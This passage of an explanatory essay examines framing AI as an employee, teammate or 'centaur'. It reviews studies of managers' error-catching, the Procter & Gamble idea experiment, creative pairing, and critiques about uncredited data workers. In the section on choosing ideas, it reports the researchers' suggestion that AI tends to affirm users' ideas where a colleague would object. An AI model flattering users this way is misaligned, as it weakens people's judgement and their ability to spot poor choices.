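The managers then reviewed budgets or job descriptions that contained deliberate errors. All received the same documents, but Wiles and colleagues varied whether they attributed them to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. According to the magazine SUCCESS, the human was called Alex, the AI employee was called Alex-3 and the tool had no name. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable.

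Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already included AI on the organisation chart. When these managers believed that an AI employee had written the documents, the share of errors they caught was 7 percentage points lower than with the "tool" label. This was a fall of about 16%, which implies a drop from roughly 44% to 37%. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for someone else to review the work, and they assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

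Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge. The manager feels less responsible, but nobody can hold the AI responsible. One manager they interviewed said a company would not give an AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, but still blamed the technology, not the person, for the error.

This is suggestive evidence from a small group. If 23% of the 813 reliable responses came from managers with AI on the chart, there were only about 60 for each label. The researchers did not decide which organisations put AI on the chart, and those that did were more often large firms or in technology and finance, so their managers may have responded to the label for some other reason. The AI employee also had a name and the tool did not, which may have contributed. BCG's summary of the published article, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*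 (2026), reports an 18% fall in errors found but omits that this applies only to this group.

Still, the employee label had no clear benefit to offset the risk. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that the label did not increase the adoption of AI. Managers also did not apply their ordinary habits of supervising a human employee to the AI one. A company that uses the label anyway could follow the researchers' suggestion and name a person responsible for each agent's work.

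### The Cybernetic Teammate

The best-known evidence for calling AI a "teammate" concerns results. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, examined whether AI can provide the better work, different expertise and some of the enjoyment that usually come from a human colleague.

The researchers ran an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. They preregistered it, which means they recorded their plan before collecting data. They analysed data from 791 employees, who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Half of the groups could use a system based on GPT-4. Experts then scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

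| Who developed the proposal | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The person with AI scored 0.13 higher, and the reported standard errors imply a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.35. Adding AI to a pair raised average quality by 0.15, but this could be due to chance. Pairs with AI were significantly more likely than people working alone without it to produce a proposal in the top 10%.

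AI also seemed to supply some of the missing colleague's expertise. Without it, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. People who used AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the day than people working alone without it. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for human pairs without AI.

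Human colleagues were more helpful than AI in choosing which idea to develop. Everyone wrote five ideas and chose one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Choosing at random would have picked the best idea 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that AI tends to affirm people's ideas, whereas a colleague may object. The AI groups still produced better proposals because they started with better ideas.

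The researchers estimate that about 60% of the gain from AI for people working alone came from AI doing what a human teammate would otherwise do. They reason that AI added 0.37 for one person but only 0.15 for a pair, so the pair must already have had some of what AI provides. They describe the estimate as indicative. The smaller gain for pairs could also have other explanations, such as proposals becoming harder to improve as they get better.

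Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about AI as a teammate. People in the AI groups received an extra hour of training and a list of suggested prompts, so the gain came from the training and the AI together. They had signed up to learn about AI, which may have made using it more exciting. The experiment had no proposals written by AI alone, so it shows augmentation but cannot test for synergy.

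More basically, a person using AI can do as well as two people without the AI being a teammate. One clerk with a spreadsheet may match two clerks without one, but that does not make the spreadsheet a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* itself cites a definition of a workplace team as people who share interdependence and responsibility for tasks and collective results. GPT-4 was not responsible for the result in the sense of being answerable for it. The experiment does show that AI can replace some of what a teammate contributes, which is what a company needs to know when deciding how many people to assign to a project.

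### Human pairs and human-AI pairs at creative work

A Pennsylvania State University study compared human and AI partners more directly. Two of the researchers, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, described it in *Q&A: Are humans or AI better creative partners?* (McAuliffe, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned people to work with another person or with an AI, forming 68 human pairs and 72 human-AI pairs. Partners took turns suggesting unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and writing stories.

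The human-AI pairs suggested about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 for the human pairs. The AI's suggestions averaged about 13 words, versus three for people's. After the researchers accounted for this difference in length, the human-AI pairs no longer seemed more original than the human pairs.

The human pairs produced more varied ideas, measured by how far apart the ideas were in meaning, and their lead grew as they kept working together. People's own ideas were also less varied when their partner was an AI, so the AI's suggestions alone did not cause the difference. Lai thinks people may have been less engaged when working with AI. Beaty adds that people draw on their own odd experiences, while a language model learns to produce likely text.

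This doesn't contradict the Procter & Gamble result, because the two studies measured different things. An AI can improve each employee's proposal while giving many employees similar suggestions. *The Cybernetic Teammate* found that the gap in quality between each group's best and worst ideas stayed about the same with AI, but ideas of equal quality can be nearly identical or completely different. A manager who needs one solid proposal quickly might therefore prefer to give an employee AI, but pairing the employee with a colleague might work better if the manager wants a wide range of ideas.

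### Centaurs and cyborgs

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants using GPT-4 and described two ways of working with AI. *Centaurs* divide a task into parts, doing some themselves and giving the others to the AI. *Cyborgs* go back and forth with the AI on each part. A centaur writing a market report might do the analysis herself and have the AI draft the text. A cyborg might ask for an analysis, challenge one of its assumptions, rewrite a paragraph and ask the AI to continue from there.

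By this definition, the freestyle chess champions were closer to cyborgs, since they went back and forth with their engines within a single turn.

The distinction leads to some predictions. A centaur has to know in advance which parts the AI does well. If she is wrong, she may give it the part it does worst, but she forms her own judgement on the parts she keeps. A cyborg can correct an error before the rest of the work depends on it. But because she forms her view while working with the AI, she may be less able to notice a mistake they share. Tentative evidence that synergy is higher when people and AI handle different parts of a task favours the centaur's approach.

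Steven Randazzo and colleagues later added *self-automators*, who hand over the whole task and accept the result with little change. They concluded that centaurs deepened their knowledge of their own field, cyborgs became better at using AI, and self-automators did neither. But the consultants chose their own styles, so people who wanted to learn may have been more likely to work as centaurs.

These styles are hard to distinguish from the finished work alone. At Procter & Gamble, many participants submitted proposals in which over 75% of the sentences came from the AI almost unchanged, and a smaller number kept none of the AI's sentences. A copied proposal could have come from a self-automator who took the first answer or a cyborg who questioned the AI for hours and took the tenth, so a researcher has to look at the conversation to know which.

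Unlike the raters behind Saghafian and Idan's centaurs, a consultant who divides up a task can take a part back from the AI.

### The people who trained the partner

"Collaboration" contains the word "labour", and Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, asks whose labour it refers to. This is fairly simple to answer for ordinary software. Adobe pays programmers to build Photoshop, and designers get credit for what they make with it. AI adds a third group, the people who label examples or judge answers so that the system can learn. A user who calls the AI her collaborator credits the machine with these people's work. Sarkar concludes that human-AI collaboration is really collaboration between people, "distanced and disguised".

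Sarkar draws a historical comparison with the papershell pecan. Antoine, an enslaved gardener in Louisiana, found a way to cultivate it, and a later owner of the plantation won an award for the nuts in 1876. Sarkar argues that people can enjoy a product more comfortably when they never see who produced it, though he accepts that the suffering of data workers does not approach that of enslaved people.

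He reports low pay. Some workers, from Kenya to the Philippines, earned less than $30 a week, and starting pay at Infolks, an Indian labelling company, was about $200 a month. Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT's filters earned less than $2 an hour, and many suffered lasting psychological harm. Workers in India had little chance of promotion, and those who tried to move into machine learning were told they lacked the skills.

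These figures date from 2023 or earlier and cover several kinds of work, such as labelling toxic text for a filter and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Some newer projects require a degree or a medical qualification. Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose what they pay raters in their descriptions of recent models, so it is difficult to know how well Sarkar's examples represent the people who train leading models in 2026.

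Poor conditions can also affect the judgements workers give. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an employer can often reject a worker's answers and refuse to pay, and the worker has little chance of appeal. Workers therefore have a strong reason to give the answer they think the instructions call for, even when they believe the instructions are wrong. Sarkar also cites interviews in which AI developers described the health workers, farmers and other experts who labelled their data as "lazy" or "non-compliant". The developers responded with surveillance and penalties, which left the experts less room to express complicated judgements.

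Sarkar would call AI a tool. He writes that nobody speaks of a collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer, and he doesn't think a model's ability to write stories justifies an exception. Calling AI a tool avoids crediting the machine, but it gives raters no more credit than "team" or "centaur" does, because people rarely ask who made a tool. Sarkar's own account of ordinary tools includes only the maker and the user. More usefully, he proposes that anyone who does speak of an AI partner should acknowledge the people whose skills and knowledge the system reproduces.

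### The reverse centaur

In a centaur, a person directs the work and a machine supplies extra power. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who serves a machine, working under its direction and supplying whatever it still lacks, such as hands or someone to take the blame. One of his examples is a delivery driver who has to meet a quota while AI cameras watch her.

The same job can be either kind. Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary AI employee called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to orders, summarises any discrepancies and recommends whether to pay. A human manager must approve each payment. If she can open the invoices, ask questions and hold up a payment, she is using the AI to do her job better. If she has to approve 200 invoices an hour, she has 18 seconds for each and can do little but agree. She still has the formal authority to refuse, but the AI's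 summary largely determines her decision, and she will probably have to explain any mistake.

Some data workers clearly fall on the wrong side of this line. Sarkar reports that TikTok moderators had to review as many as 1,000 videos a day, sometimes in languages they did not know, and watched them at three times normal speed. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than 30 seconds per video. The raters in OpenAI's early work on summaries also worked to someone else's standard, but they could ask the researchers what it was and the reasons for it.

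Some researchers therefore give raters some credit when they use "centaur". Saghafian and Idan do better than most, because their definition makes people's judgement a necessary part of the model. But they credit human intuition in general, which enters their formula as a set of parameters. Their definition doesn't take into account how much raters were paid or whether they agreed with the instructions they followed.

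Calling a person who uses a chatbot a "centaur" leaves out the people who rated the model's answers. A centaur has one human half, and readers will assume that half is the user. A developer who wanted to credit the raters could publish how many there were, where they lived, what they earned and what instructions they followed. OpenAI published some of this for InstructGPT in 2022, including its rating instructions and the results of a survey of some of its raters.
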